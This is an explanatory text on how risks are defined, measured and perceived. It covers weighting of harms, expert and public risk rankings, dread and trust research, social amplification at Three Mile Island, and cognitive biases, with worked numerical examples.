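Suppose 1,000 miners dig a million tons a year and 2 of them die. The owners then buy machines, and 500 miners dig the same amount, with an average of 1.2 deaths a year. Deaths per million tons have fallen from 2 to 1.2, while deaths per 1,000 miners have risen from 2 to 2.4. Psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's *Risk: A Guide to Controversy* likewise attributes the difference between these two measures in the real figures to rising productivity.

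Crouch and Wilson thought deaths per ton was the better measure for a country that needs a certain amount of coal, but that deaths per employee might be more relevant to a labour leader. Both measures can be arithmetically correct. A minister who wants to know how many people will die to heat the country's homes needs a different measure from a miner deciding whether to take the job.

### Choosing which harms to count

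The US National Research Council's *Understanding Risk* (1996) lists nine ways to measure the risk of death alone, including deaths per facility, deaths per million dollars of product, and deaths per million people within a certain distance of the source. Suppose a plant in a region of a million people causes 2 deaths a year, both among the 10,000 people who live nearby. The annual death rate is 200 per million among those residents, but 2 per million across the region.

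Loss of life expectancy gives a different ranking again. Suppose one hazard kills 10 people who would each have lived another 50 years, and another kills 30 people who would each have lived another 10. The second causes three times as many deaths, but the first causes a loss of 500 years of life, compared with 300 for the second. Counting deaths gives equal weight to the old and the young, and to a motorcyclist who dies in a crash and the pedestrian he kills. The National Research Council points out that this equal weighting is also a value judgement, though many people would defend it.

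Some hazards do most of their damage in ways other than killing or injuring people. In 1987 two men in Brazil looking for scrap metal opened a capsule of radioactive caesium. Four people died and about 50 others needed treatment. The clean-up cost $20 million, and the wholesale value of farm products from the whole state then fell by half. The committee took this case from Freudenburg, who used it to show how much an assessor can miss by counting only deaths and injuries.

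Fear is a more disputed kind of harm. Fischhoff argues that a hazard can harm people even if the accident never happens, because worrying takes time and energy, and stress can damage their health. If analysts count this, they have to choose between the fear people feel and the fear they would feel if they knew the best available evidence. The first is the actual harm, but counting it penalises a technology that people fear without good reason and rewards one that has escaped notice. An industry could also lower its measured risk by keeping people ignorant.

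Analysts also have to decide whose harm to include, and when. If they discount future deaths at 5% a year, as economists might discount money, a death today counts as much as

$$1.05^{100} \approx 131$$

deaths in a century. Over the thousands of years for which nuclear waste stays dangerous, discounting at this rate makes almost any harm negligible. Many people find this unacceptable. If analysts don't discount at all, the very distant future may dominate the total, although nobody knows who will be living near the waste or what they will be able to do about it.

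People may even disagree about which hazard to assess. Chester, an industrial city in Pennsylvania with about 40,000 mostly poor and Black residents, already had two oil refineries, a waste incinerator and several other hazardous sites when a company proposed a plant to clean contaminated soil. The state's environmental agency planned to estimate how much risk the new plant would add. City representatives objected that residents already bore more than their share of risk. The estimate of added risk would be about the same for Chester as for a clean suburb, so it could not address their complaint. The regional office of the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) agreed to assess the city's pollution as a whole.

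### Ranking energy technologies

One way to handle several kinds of harm is to measure each separately and then decide how much each should matter. Fischhoff, Watson and Hope did this in *Defining Risk* (1984). They scored six competing energy technologies on several kinds of harm, gave each kind a weight, and added up the results:

$$R = \sum_j w_j s_j$$

Here $s_j$ is a technology's score on harm $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that harm. They found that the relative riskiness of the six technologies depended on the definition of risk. They call defining risk a political act because the definition expresses the definers' values about which consequences matter most.

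The effect is easy to reproduce with four invented power plants. A score of 0 means no harm and 100 means the worst harm on the scale.

| | Deaths among the public | Deaths among workers | Public fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 80 | 30 | 20 |
| Plant B | 20 | 90 | 10 |
| Plant C | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Plant D | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Suppose a health official gives the three harms weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A union leader prefers 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and a mayor who has to calm the neighbours prefers 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5.

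| | Health official | Union leader | Mayor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | **59** | 44 | 40 |
| Plant B | 40 | **61** | 29 |
| Plant C | 22 | 25 | **57** |
| Plant D | 6.5 | 8 | 6 |

Each of the three ranks a different plant as the most dangerous, although they agree on every score. An analyst who counts only one kind of harm gives all the others a weight of zero. This favours technologies that do a little harm in many different ways, because most of that harm is left out of the total.

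All three rank plant D as the safest. Any other positive weights would give the same result, because D does the least harm of every kind. So values can affect a ranking without determining all of it.

### Whether a hazard has a real risk

There are three common views of what these calculations describe. Realists hold that a hazard has a true risk, whether or not anyone knows it, and that a good analysis comes close to it. In a 1980 paper, the engineers Chauncey Starr and Chris Whipple treated quantitative analysis as the core of any risk assessment. They described analysts as inventing simplified models from data that "may or may not be correct", so they did not think every official figure was true. They recognised that intuitive judgements have great political influence. But they thought disagreements about risk came from different beliefs about probabilities or different values placed on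 the outcomes, and they hoped that better information about probabilities would calm the public's fears.

Slovic agrees that dangers are real but writes that "there is no such thing as 'real risk' or 'objective risk'". In his view, people invented the concept of risk to help them cope with danger and uncertainty. An engineer's estimate of the probability of a nuclear accident depends on a theoretical model, and she uses judgement to build the model and choose its inputs. People without technical training also have models and assumptions, and may care about features that hers leaves out, such as whether those exposed to the hazard agreed to it. Slovic calls defining risk "an exercise in power", because whoever chooses the definition largely decides which option will look best.

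The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette calls her position between these two scientific proceduralism. *Competing Conceptions of Risk* (Thompson and Dean 1996) explains that she regards probabilities as central to risk and wants assessors to use objective data, but thinks that nobody can estimate the probabilities without making value judgements. For instance, an analyst chooses whether to calculate the cancer rate from a chemical for a whole population or for poor people exposed to it both at work and at home. Shrader-Frechette therefore wants several assessments, each informed by the values of a different group, and public negotiation over how to use them. She still thinks some assessments are better than others, because evidence can count against an assessment.

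Freudenburg is close to the realists on this point. His distinction between real and calculated risk makes sense only if there is a real risk that the calculation can get wrong. Someone who thought all estimates were equally good could accuse analysts of ignoring the public's concerns, but not of underestimating the danger.

### How groups choose their dangers

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked why different groups worry about different things. Their *Risk and Culture* (1982) is the best-known statement of the cultural theory of risk. Nobody can attend to every danger, and they argued that the ones people pick out reflect and support the way they live together.

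One of Douglas and Wildavsky's examples is a belief among the Hima of Africa that it is dangerous for women to come into contact with cattle. Thompson and Dean explain that, on this theory, there is little point in arguing with the Hima about the probability of harm, because the belief helps to organise their society by marking who may do what, rather than identifying a physical threat. Douglas and Wildavsky thought that in every society, including modern industrial ones, what people say about risk shows something about their place in it.

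Shrader-Frechette used Douglas and Wildavsky as examples of relativists, who see risk as a purely subjective reaction. Thompson and Dean think she misread them, because there can be facts about how often each danger kills people even if a separate explanation is needed for why a group notices some dangers and ignores others. They also think she was unfair to Starr, her example of the opposite extreme. He had written about why people accept voluntary risks more readily than involuntary ones, so he did not think that data settled everything.

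Cultural theory can explain why a danger gets attention, but not whether it deserves that attention. Suppose a group that distrusts big companies campaigns against a pesticide, while the manufacturer's engineers, who admire industry, call it harmless. The theory might predict both reactions, but someone still has to study the people who use the pesticide to find out whether it causes cancer. The theory is more useful for questioning how hazards are chosen for study. An agency might correctly estimate the risk of every chemical it studies and still give a misleading picture if the people who chose the chemicals all had similar worries.

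### Whether risk has to involve probability

Thompson and Dean think many of these disputes are really about whether probability is essential to risk. They describe two extremes and place actual writers between them.

At one extreme, the *probabilist* holds that the probability of an event is what makes something a risk. A risk may also be unfamiliar or involuntary, and people may care a great deal about that, but those features don't make it a risk. At the other extreme, the *contextualist* holds that no single feature belongs to all risks, just as none belongs to all games. On this view, probability is one feature of risk among several, and in some situations it hardly matters.

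Starr and Whipple are close to the probabilist end. Shrader-Frechette is a weaker probabilist, and Slovic adopts the comparison with games. In practice, a probabilist who meets worried residents will probably try to explain the probabilities to them, while a contextualist will first try to find out what they mean by "risky". They may mean that a technology is unfamiliar, or that they have no control over it, and a lower probability would not address either complaint.

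The contextualist has good legal examples to show that probability doesn't always settle what to do, but they don't show that there can be a risk with no chance involved. If a worker knowingly and freely accepted a danger, a court may not need to know its probability to decide his claim. If his employer forced him into it, the exact probability may matter just as little. But if everyone knew that a pill was harmless, it would be odd to call it a risk, even if it was unfamiliar and people had been forced to take it. Thompson and Dean accept that hardly anyone's working idea of risk leaves out uncertainty altogether.

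Risk seems to require uncertainty about something people care about, but not a numerical probability. This is close to Aven and Renn's definition, and it fits ordinary speech, since people talked about risks long before anyone could calculate them.

Thompson and Dean also offer a reason why so many analysts find the probabilist view natural. A government agency or company usually tells them which events to study, such as cancers caused by a particular chemical. By then someone else has made most of the value judgements, so the analysts see their work as only a search for facts.

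### Values in an estimate and errors in it

Values enter every estimate of risk, but some estimates are still more correct than others. In the coal figures, for example, someone's values may lead her to ask about deaths per miner, but they can't change the answer for 1954, which was 1.40 per 1,000 miners. An opponent who prefers deaths per ton can accept that figure and argue that it is the wrong one to use, but he would be mistaken if he claimed that it was 3 per 1,000.

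Slovic's evidence about how people respond to information has a similar limit. Researchers asked people to imagine having lung cancer and choosing between surgery and radiation. One group read that 68% of surgical patients were alive after a year, and another that 32% had died. In the first group 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the second, and the wording swayed doctors as easily as everyone else. The study shows there may be no neutral way to present a risk. But both descriptions reported the same survival rate, and a hospital that claimed 90% survival would have misled both groups.

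Critics of official estimates also need some estimates to be more correct than others. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, radioactive caesium fell on sheep farms in Cumbria, in northern England. Government scientists expected the soil to trap it quickly, and officials told farmers that their lambs would be affected for only a few weeks. According to the National Research Council, the scientists had apparently relied on the behaviour of clay soils in southern England. Cumbria's acidic, peaty soils did not hold the caesium, so it kept passing through the grass into the sheep for much longer. Officials also advised farmers to keep their flocks out of the valleys, which was impossible on unfenced land. The farmers could fairly complain both that nobody had asked them and that the forecast was false.

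Values are harder to separate from accuracy when the evidence is weak. Suppose a chemical gives tumours to one laboratory animal in ten, and the animals would not otherwise get them. A laboratory that tests 10 animals has a

$$0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$$

chance of seeing no tumours at all. With 50 animals the chance is about 0.5%. If the laboratory can afford 500 animals, it has to choose between testing 50 chemicals badly and 10 chemicals well. Fischhoff reports the criticism that studies with small samples implicitly value chemicals more than people, since they make it likelier that a dangerous chemical will pass.

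Choosing a standard of proof also involves values. Thompson and Dean report that the philosopher Carl Cranor contrasts scientists, who want to be at least 95% sure before they announce a discovery, with civil courts, which decide for the side with the better evidence. If the evidence makes it 80% likely that a chemical caused a worker's illness, the court should find for the worker, while a scientist may decline to say that it did. The court and the scientist can agree on the 80% and still disagree about how much proof to require, because a false accusation and a missed danger have different consequences in the two settings.

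In both cases, an analyst can limit the influence of her values by reporting what she did. "No tumours in 10 animals" is much less misleading than "safe", because readers can work out how little it proves. She can't remove the influence completely, because when she extrapolates from rats to people, two reasonable models may give very different answers, and the data may not show which is better. Even if several estimates are defensible, many others can still be rejected. The Lewis panel, for example, did not know how often three control rods would fail together, but it could see that taking the square root was arbitrary.

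Slovic is right that a single event may not have one "real risk" independent of how people describe it, a point realists often overlook. A man about to drive home at 3 a.m. on a Sunday could be counted among all drivers, people who drive at that hour, or sober people who drive at that hour. Each group's average risk per mile is a real frequency, and the three averages differ. Each group is a *reference class*, the set of past cases from which an analyst estimates a frequency. As she learns more about the man, the class narrows until he is its only member and she has no frequency to count.

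This does not make all estimates equally good. Suppose one analyst predicts that 10 of 1,000 valves will stick next year, another predicts 100, and 12 stick. The first was more accurate, regardless of either analyst's views on nuclear power. Slovic doesn't claim otherwise, and says that technical analysis is vital to make risk decisions better informed and more consistent. But it may take centuries to check an estimate of the chance of a core melt in this way, so outsiders have more reason to ask where the analyst's assumptions came from.

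### Alternating analysis and deliberation

If analysts cannot settle from data which harms matter, other people have to help decide. *Understanding Risk* proposes combining analysis with deliberation. Analysis is answering factual questions with rigorous methods that other experts can repeat. Deliberation is any process in which people discuss an issue, consider the evidence and try to persuade one another. The National Research Council notes that scientists already deliberate when they review each other's papers. Its committee wanted officials and the people affected by a decision to take part too, from the start.

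Agencies had often finished most of the analysis before asking for comments. The Council itself had earlier endorsed separating the facts of analysis from the social process of evaluating them, and Bradbury (1998) criticised it for this in *Expanding the Rationale for Analysis and Deliberation*. The Cumbrian case supports her criticism. Deciding what to measure is different from judging how accurately one has measured it, but scientists may need farmers' help with both.

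Suppose an agency has to decide whether to restrict a pesticide. Officials, growers, farm workers and scientists first discuss which harms to study and what the agency could do about them. Scientists then estimate how much of the pesticide reaches the workers, assuming that everyone wears gloves. The workers reply that 60% of them don't, and the scientists find that people without gloves absorb ten times as much. The average exposure is then

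$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 10 = 6.4$$

times the original estimate. The scientists revise their figures, and the group may decide that it now needs to know why so few workers wear gloves. This can go on for several rounds before the agency makes its decision, for which it remains legally responsible.

The alternation has produced useful changes in practice. At the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State, a group with members from many sides asked for different analyses depending on whether people would later farm the land. This was sensible because someone who grows food on contaminated soil may be exposed in ways that a visitor is not.

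The process takes money and time. Agencies may need new kinds of experts, and people without technical training need help to follow the discussion. The National Research Council admits that broader participation might cause confusion and let non-scientific concerns intrude on scientific decisions. Anyone who gains from delay can also keep asking for more analysis. The Council's main reply is that leaving people out also causes delay, because they go to court or attack the technical details when their real objection is to a harm nobody studied. It also recommends matching the effort to the decision. A national store for nuclear waste may justify years of discussion, but an agency that issues thousands of small permits can discuss the general procedure once and review it from time to time.

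Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, show how opposition can block waste facilities. Of 34 solid-waste incinerators proposed for California in the 1980s, 28 stalled or never went ahead, and 81 applications for hazardous-waste facilities led to only 6 new ones. They recommend that residents investigate a proposal themselves, negotiate its terms and have the right to refuse it, and they report evidence that such principles have helped some projects succeed. But if every community refuses, the waste stays where it is, which has its own risks.

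In 1996 there was little evidence that deliberation works. The National Research Council's committee wrote that there was "little systematic knowledge about what works", and it based its claim that the process would often save time largely on experience. It acknowledged that in many of its own examples nobody had carefully evaluated the results, and there was no clear definition of success. Agreement within a group can also fail to settle the dispute over what counts as harm. After a project in California used deliberation to rank the state's environmental risks, political opponents overturned its conclusions, arguing that it was unscientific to consider certain risks to human welfare.

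Critics can also object that deliberation lets the loudest party set the terms. The committee recognised part of this problem. When an agency holds an open public meeting, the people who come tend to belong to organised groups with the time and money to follow its announcements, while those who don't yet know that a decision affects them stay at home. The agency can choose representatives instead, but then it has to decide who speaks for whom. It can also select people at random, as the organisers of a transport plan in Boulder, Colorado, did when they consulted 147 residents. But a small random sample may miss the few families who live next to the site, and some members will have more time and knowledge than others. None of these methods allows future generations to take part.

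Some methods divide the work so that no group controls all of it. European organisers have used one in which interest groups name the issues, scientists estimate the risks, and randomly chosen citizens then weigh the options. An agency can also pay for poorer groups to have their own technical advisers. These measures reduce the advantage of the loudest party but probably don't remove it.

The objection is still weaker than it appears, because somebody chooses the harms and their weights even when nobody deliberates, perhaps an official following her agency's habits or a company that has hired the only analysts. Open discussion at least makes the choice easier to see. Discussion is most dangerous when the participants bargain over facts. If the union leader shouts loudest, he may persuade everyone to give workers' deaths a weight of 0.6, and plant B will come out as the most dangerous. He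 should not be able to raise plant D's score for workers' deaths from 10 to 90 unless he has evidence that more workers die there. The analysts can protect the rest of the group by publishing the scores separately and showing the totals under each party's weights, so that people can see which conclusions depend on whose weights are used.

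## Why the public and the experts rank risks differently

The union leader and the health official ranked the power plants differently only because they weighted the harms differently. In real disputes, people may also disagree about how likely or how bad the harms are. Researchers have spent decades trying to find out how much each kind of disagreement contributes to the gap between expert and public rankings.

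In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics to infer people's preferences about risk. He argued that a society reaches an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its social costs by trial, error and correction. If so, the death rates that people already live with show what they will accept.

Starr measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure, and benefit in dollars. For similar benefits, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, as from dangers imposed on them. The accepted risk $R$ also rose roughly with the cube of the benefit $B$:

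$$R \propto B^3$$

An activity worth twice as much could therefore be eight times as dangerous. Starr suggested that people judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease. Disease kills about one person for every million hours lived. A year has 8,760 hours, so the risk is a little under 1% a year.

The weak point in Starr's argument is the assumption that people accept the risks they live with. A smoker in 1940 did not know what cigarettes would do to him, and a miner may have had no other job available. Starr also estimated that conventional power stations caused about four deaths a year per million kilowatts, and used this as a benchmark for nuclear plants. Like any expected number of deaths, this benchmark does not distinguish scattered deaths from a single disaster.

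### Asking people directly

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested Starr's assumption by asking people directly. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), they recruited 76 people in Oregon, all members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation) or their spouses. Some rated the benefits to society of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, while others rated the risk of dying from them. They gave the lowest item a 10 and rated the others relative to it. Both groups then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity should be.

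In about half the answers, people judged that the activity should be safer, and in only 40% they judged its risk acceptable. This is strong evidence against inferring people's preferences from death rates, at least for this group. Starr was partly right about benefits, because people tolerated somewhat more risk from activities they thought more useful. The correlations were 0.42 among those who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits.

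The participants also rated every hazard on nine seven-point scales. These covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon it does harm, how well scientists and the people exposed understand it, how far skill can prevent the harm, how new it is, whether it kills many people at once, how much people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. Ratings on many of the scales tended to rise and fall together, so factor analysis, which replaces overlapping scales with a few underlying ones, could reduce the nine to two. The first, dread, combined gut-level fear with catastrophic and fatal consequences, and the second, unfamiliarity, combined newness, delayed effects and poor understanding.

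Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 survey with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013, of whom 33 rated the risks. Their ranking of the 30 risks had a correlation of 0.83 with the earlier one. Nuclear power stood out in their average ratings.

| Scale from 1 to 7 | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | All 30 hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 5.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
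| Controllable by those exposed | 2.2 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Kills many at once | 6.0 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Dreaded | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Unknown to science | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

Nuclear power is near the extreme on the first four scales and close to average on the last. These people dreaded it even though they thought scientists understood its dangers about as well as those of most other things on the list.

People did not always want the activities they rated as highly risky to be made safer. In 1978, they tended to want the greatest safety improvements in the activities they considered riskiest, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. In 2013, the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Those who rated the risks gave nuclear power 64 and motor vehicles 50, but wanted driving to be nearly eight times safer and nuclear power two and a half times safer.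 They rated handguns riskiest, at 77, but on average wanted no change in their safety.

### Fifteen experts

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein compared lay people's rankings of the 30 hazards with those of 15 professional risk assessors. The lay people were 40 League members, 30 students and 25 members of a business and community service club.

| Rank out of 30 (1 = riskiest) | League members | Students | Club members | Experts |
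|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts' risk ratings correlated at 0.92 with the number of people each hazard killed in a year, compared with between 0.50 and 0.62 for the lay groups' ratings. The experts rated risk almost as if they were estimating expected deaths.

Mistaken beliefs about death tolls do not explain why the lay groups ranked nuclear power as they did. League members ranked it first, but when the researchers asked them how many people it would kill in an average year, their typical answer was about 20, the lowest for any hazard on the list. For a particularly disastrous year, they multiplied the figure by more than 100, so they presumably ranked it first because of what it might do in a bad year.

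The experts' ranking deserves some caution too. Fifteen is a small sample, and it included a geographer, a lawyer and an economist, who had no special knowledge of surgery or reactors. The experts may have agreed with the death statistics because their profession defines risk that way, rather than because they knew more about each hazard.

Slovic (1987) concluded from this research, in *Perception of risk*, that well-intended policies may fail if safety regulators do not understand how others think about risk.

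### Sjöberg's doubts about dread

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that the dread model explains much less than its reputation suggests. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), he estimated that it explains around 20% of the variation in people's perceived risk. Supporters had reported far higher figures, mostly because they analysed each hazard's average rating.

Averaging can produce that difference by itself. Suppose dread perfectly predicts how a hazard's average rating compares with the others, but individuals differ so much that their personal deviations have four times the variance of the averages. For one person's ratings, dread explains

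$$\frac{1}{1+4} = 20\%$$

of the variance. If a researcher averages the ratings of 75 people, most of the personal deviations cancel out, and dread explains

$$\frac{1}{1+4/75} \approx 95\%$$

Both figures are correct. The higher one helps explain why a country worries more about reactors than bicycles, and the lower one helps explain why one neighbour worries more than another. Fox-Glassman and Weber also found much disagreement between individuals. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement among their participants about perceived risk was 0.37, compared with 0.50 in 1978.

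Sjöberg also suspected that dread was partly a result of thinking something risky, so using it to explain perceived risk was close to circular. He found that newness added little to the explanation, while the belief that a technology interferes with nature, which the model had left out, added a good deal. The contents of the two factors have also shifted between studies. Whether a risk was voluntary belonged with unfamiliarity in 1978 but with dread in 2013.

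In other work, Sjöberg asked people how much they wanted the authorities to reduce various risks. Their answers followed the severity of the consequences more closely than the probability of harm. This supports the old observation that many people who call for action on a "great risk" mean the size of the possible harm rather than its expected value, even if their ratings of risk also reflect other things.

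### From a stuck valve to a worldwide loss

The accident at Three Mile Island probably killed nobody, yet few accidents in American history have cost society so much. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, use the accident to show how an event that does little physical damage can have large effects. They take the idea of amplification from communications theory, in which each transmitter strengthens some parts of a signal and weakens others before sending it on.

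The process starts with an event, in this case a stuck valve and a partly melted core. Hardly anyone saw it directly, so most people relied on signals such as company statements, news reports and conversations with neighbours. Scientists, officials, reporters and friends all act as relay stations. They notice only part of what they hear, interpret it and pass on their own version. During the accident, NRC staff feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. News reports spread the week's most frightening message, that within two days the bubble could blow the head off the reactor and release radioactive material. The warning came from an expert's mistake, because the bubble had too little oxygen to explode.

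People then interpret the signals. A train crash that kills many passengers may cause little alarm beyond their families and friends, because people know roughly how trains fail, but a small accident at a reactor may suggest that the people in charge neither understand nor control it and that worse accidents are coming. Kasperson and colleagues call this the event's *signal value*. When the governor advised the few thousand pregnant women and young children within five miles of Three Mile Island to leave, about 144,000 people left.

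People's responses cause further losses. The accident devastated the company that owned the plant, and regulators imposed stricter rules on the whole industry. Opposition to nuclear power grew, reactors elsewhere ran less, and the accident may have made people more worried about chemical factories and genetic engineering. Kasperson and colleagues compare these effects to the ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. They also describe how Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese. French rivals were delighted at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, then fell by more than 25%.

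The response can also change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutting down and restarting are the riskiest stages of operation.

Society can also weaken risk signals. Kasperson and colleagues point to the low public interest in indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt. The weakening can begin with the assessors, as it did in 1984 when the EPA studied ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. The public was particularly anxious about food and water at the time, and the agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source. The public heard a lot about tainted food but very little about exposure through the air.

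Kasperson and colleagues think a strong public response can correct a calculation that leaves out the later losses, so by "amplification" they do not mean that the experts had the true signal and everyone else distorted it. At Three Mile Island, the fear of an explosion was mistaken, but someone who learned that trained operators had failed for hours to notice an open valve had good reason to trust the industry's assurances less. Their framework does not separate the losses caused by the mistake from those caused by the reasonable inference, and they left it to later research to predict which events would be amplified.

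### Relying on people whose work one cannot check

Freudenburg's explanation in *Risk and Recreancy* (1993) starts with the institutions that manage risks. The sociologist Max Weber had observed that people who ride a tram usually have no idea how it works but rely on it anyway. Freudenburg argued that specialisation has made this kind of dependence more common, and with it the danger of recreancy, the failure of institutions to do the duty entrusted to them.

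A woman who lives near a reactor cannot inspect its pumps or check a fault tree, but she can find out whether the company has lied before, whether the regulator answers letters, and whether either of them gains by skimping on safety. Freudenburg thinks it is rational for her to judge the risk partly by these things. The example of the invented reactor supports him, because a smaller maintenance staff nearly tripled its chance of losing cooling while the official figure stayed the same. She would have learned more about that change from information about the staff than from the analyst's old report.

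Freudenburg tested the idea with survey data on how worried people were about facilities for handling nuclear waste. People's views on whether the responsible institutions would do their job explained roughly three times as much of the variance in concern as sociodemographic characteristics (such as age, sex and education) and ideological characteristics combined.

A ratio of three could mean 45% against 15%, or 9% against 3%, so it does not show by itself that recreancy explains most of people's concern. It also does not show whether the distrust or the concern came first. Someone who is frightened of nuclear waste may distrust the government because it wants to bury the waste near them.

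Other surveys found a similar connection. In *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990) surveyed 1,001 Nevadans and 1,201 people across the country. They compared a model in which people weigh benefits against costs with one based on perceived risk. Nevadans' willingness to accept the waste depended especially on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was and how much they trusted the Department of Energy. *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*, by Slovic, Flynn and Layman, describes more than a dozen surveys over five years, all with negative results, including a 1989 telephone survey of over 2,500 people.

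Sjöberg doubted that trust explained much of perceived risk, just as he doubted that dread did. He found that the correlation between trust and perceived risk was typically only about 0.3, so trust explained about 9% of the variance. He thought many people believed the experts were honest and competent but suspected that science did not yet know enough. This explanation differs from recreancy and calls for a different remedy. A stricter inspector might reassure someone who suspects the company of carelessness, but not someone who thinks nobody can predict what buried waste will do in 5,000 years.

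Kasperson (2011) told a congressional committee that events which damage trust have a stronger effect than those that build it. This may look unfair to an operator with a long safe record, but it can be good reasoning. Suppose a careful operator has a serious lapse in 1% of years and a careless one in 20%, and a neighbour is 90% sure that hers is careful. After a year without a lapse, she should be

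$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.99}{0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.80} \approx 92\%$$

sure. After a year with one, she should be

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.20} \approx 31\%$$

sure. It would take about 14 safe years to bring her back to 90%. The asymmetry comes from the evidence, because even careless operators get through most years safely. She would be too slow to forgive, however, if the operator had replaced its managers after the lapse and she ignored it.

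### Whether the public is ignorant or hostile to science

Freudenburg and Pastor collected evidence against a simpler explanation, held by many supporters of nuclear power, that people feared it because they knew too little or disliked science. Surveys found that Americans consistently viewed science favourably. Groups that opposed particular facilities often worked with scientists and found them helpful. Studies that accounted for several influences at once challenged the common belief that more education makes people more favourable to nuclear power.

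The industry and government had also tried informing the public. In 1967 alone, nearly five million people saw the Atomic Energy Commission's exhibitions and demonstrations. Support for nuclear power later fell anyway, and some of the steepest falls followed new information, such as the news of the accident at Three Mile Island. Communities near nuclear plants had long been more supportive than the rest of the country, but that difference seems to have ended after the accident.

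Opposition to controversial facilities rose alongside public education campaigns about them in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. This makes it hard to claim that the campaigns worked, but it does not prove that they backfired, since an agency is most likely to start a campaign where opposition is already growing.

Freudenburg and Pastor cite Kurt Finsterbusch's summary of toxic-waste cases, including 19 in which residents pointed out the problem to officials first. In 18 of those, the residents thought the officials' response was inadequate. They were judging their own dispute, so the figure does not prove that officials neglected them. But the fact that residents raised these problems first is evidence against the assumption that the public learns about dangers only from experts.

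Freudenburg and Pastor also ask who gains from calling the public irrational. A regulator's job is easier when people defer to it. But deference also lets the regulator give way to industry, lax rules make accidents more likely, and an accident brings criticism and ends the deference. An agency that dismisses its critics as emotional can keep the deference without improving the rules. In this account, public suspicion helps keep regulators strict, and too much trust can also do harm.

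They accept that some public responses are undoubtedly unreasonable and ill-informed. *Nuclear Cognition* (2022), a report on decades of research into attitudes to nuclear energy, is more critical of the public. It concludes that people tend to confuse nuclear energy with nuclear weapons, associate it with fossil fuels, and overestimate the dangers of accidents and waste. It also concludes that their opinions mostly follow their political and cultural identities. People who view science in general favourably can still make all of these mistakes.

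### Where public judgement goes wrong

Many errors come from *availability*, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, people judged that accidents killed about as many Americans as disease did. This was a factual error whatever their values, because disease killed about 15 times as many. Newspapers report fatal accidents far more often than fatal strokes, and people's estimates of how common each cause of death is tend to follow the coverage.

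The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a second problem in *Probability Neglect* (2002), arguing that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people concentrate on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. He drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid a possible loss of $20 or a possible electric shock.

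| Chance of the bad outcome | Typical payment to avoid losing $20 | Typical payment to avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

When the probability rises 99-fold, the payment to avoid losing money rises 18-fold, but the payment to avoid the shock rises by less than half. Someone who dislikes shocks may reasonably pay a lot to avoid one, but should still pay much more when it is almost certain than when it is very unlikely. So caring about different things does not explain the small increase in the right-hand column.

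Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran described how such errors spread. People who know little about a danger take other people's concern as evidence for it. Each person who joins in makes the danger seem more plausible to the next, and politicians who privately doubt it may keep quiet. Kuran and Sunstein called this an *availability cascade* and used Love Canal as an example, arguing that the alarm went well beyond the evidence of harm to residents' health. Freudenburg and Pastor described the same residents as rational people whom officials had dismissed. The residents could have been right to demand an investigation even if they were wrong about what it would find.

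Fear of a rare danger can push people towards a more common one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this switch caused about 1,500 additional road deaths in the following year, several times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes. The estimate depends on an assumption about how many people would have died on the roads otherwise, but the mechanism is hard to dispute, since driving a long distance is much more dangerous than flying.

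Governments can make similar mistakes with public money. In *Risk Within Reason*, the economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi argue that society overreacts to improbable but striking dangers, such as traces of carcinogens, and does too little about cars and diet. In 1996, Tammy Tengs and John Graham examined 185 life-saving measures in the United States, which together cost about $21 billion and saved about 56,700 lives a year. They calculated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures could have saved another 60,200.

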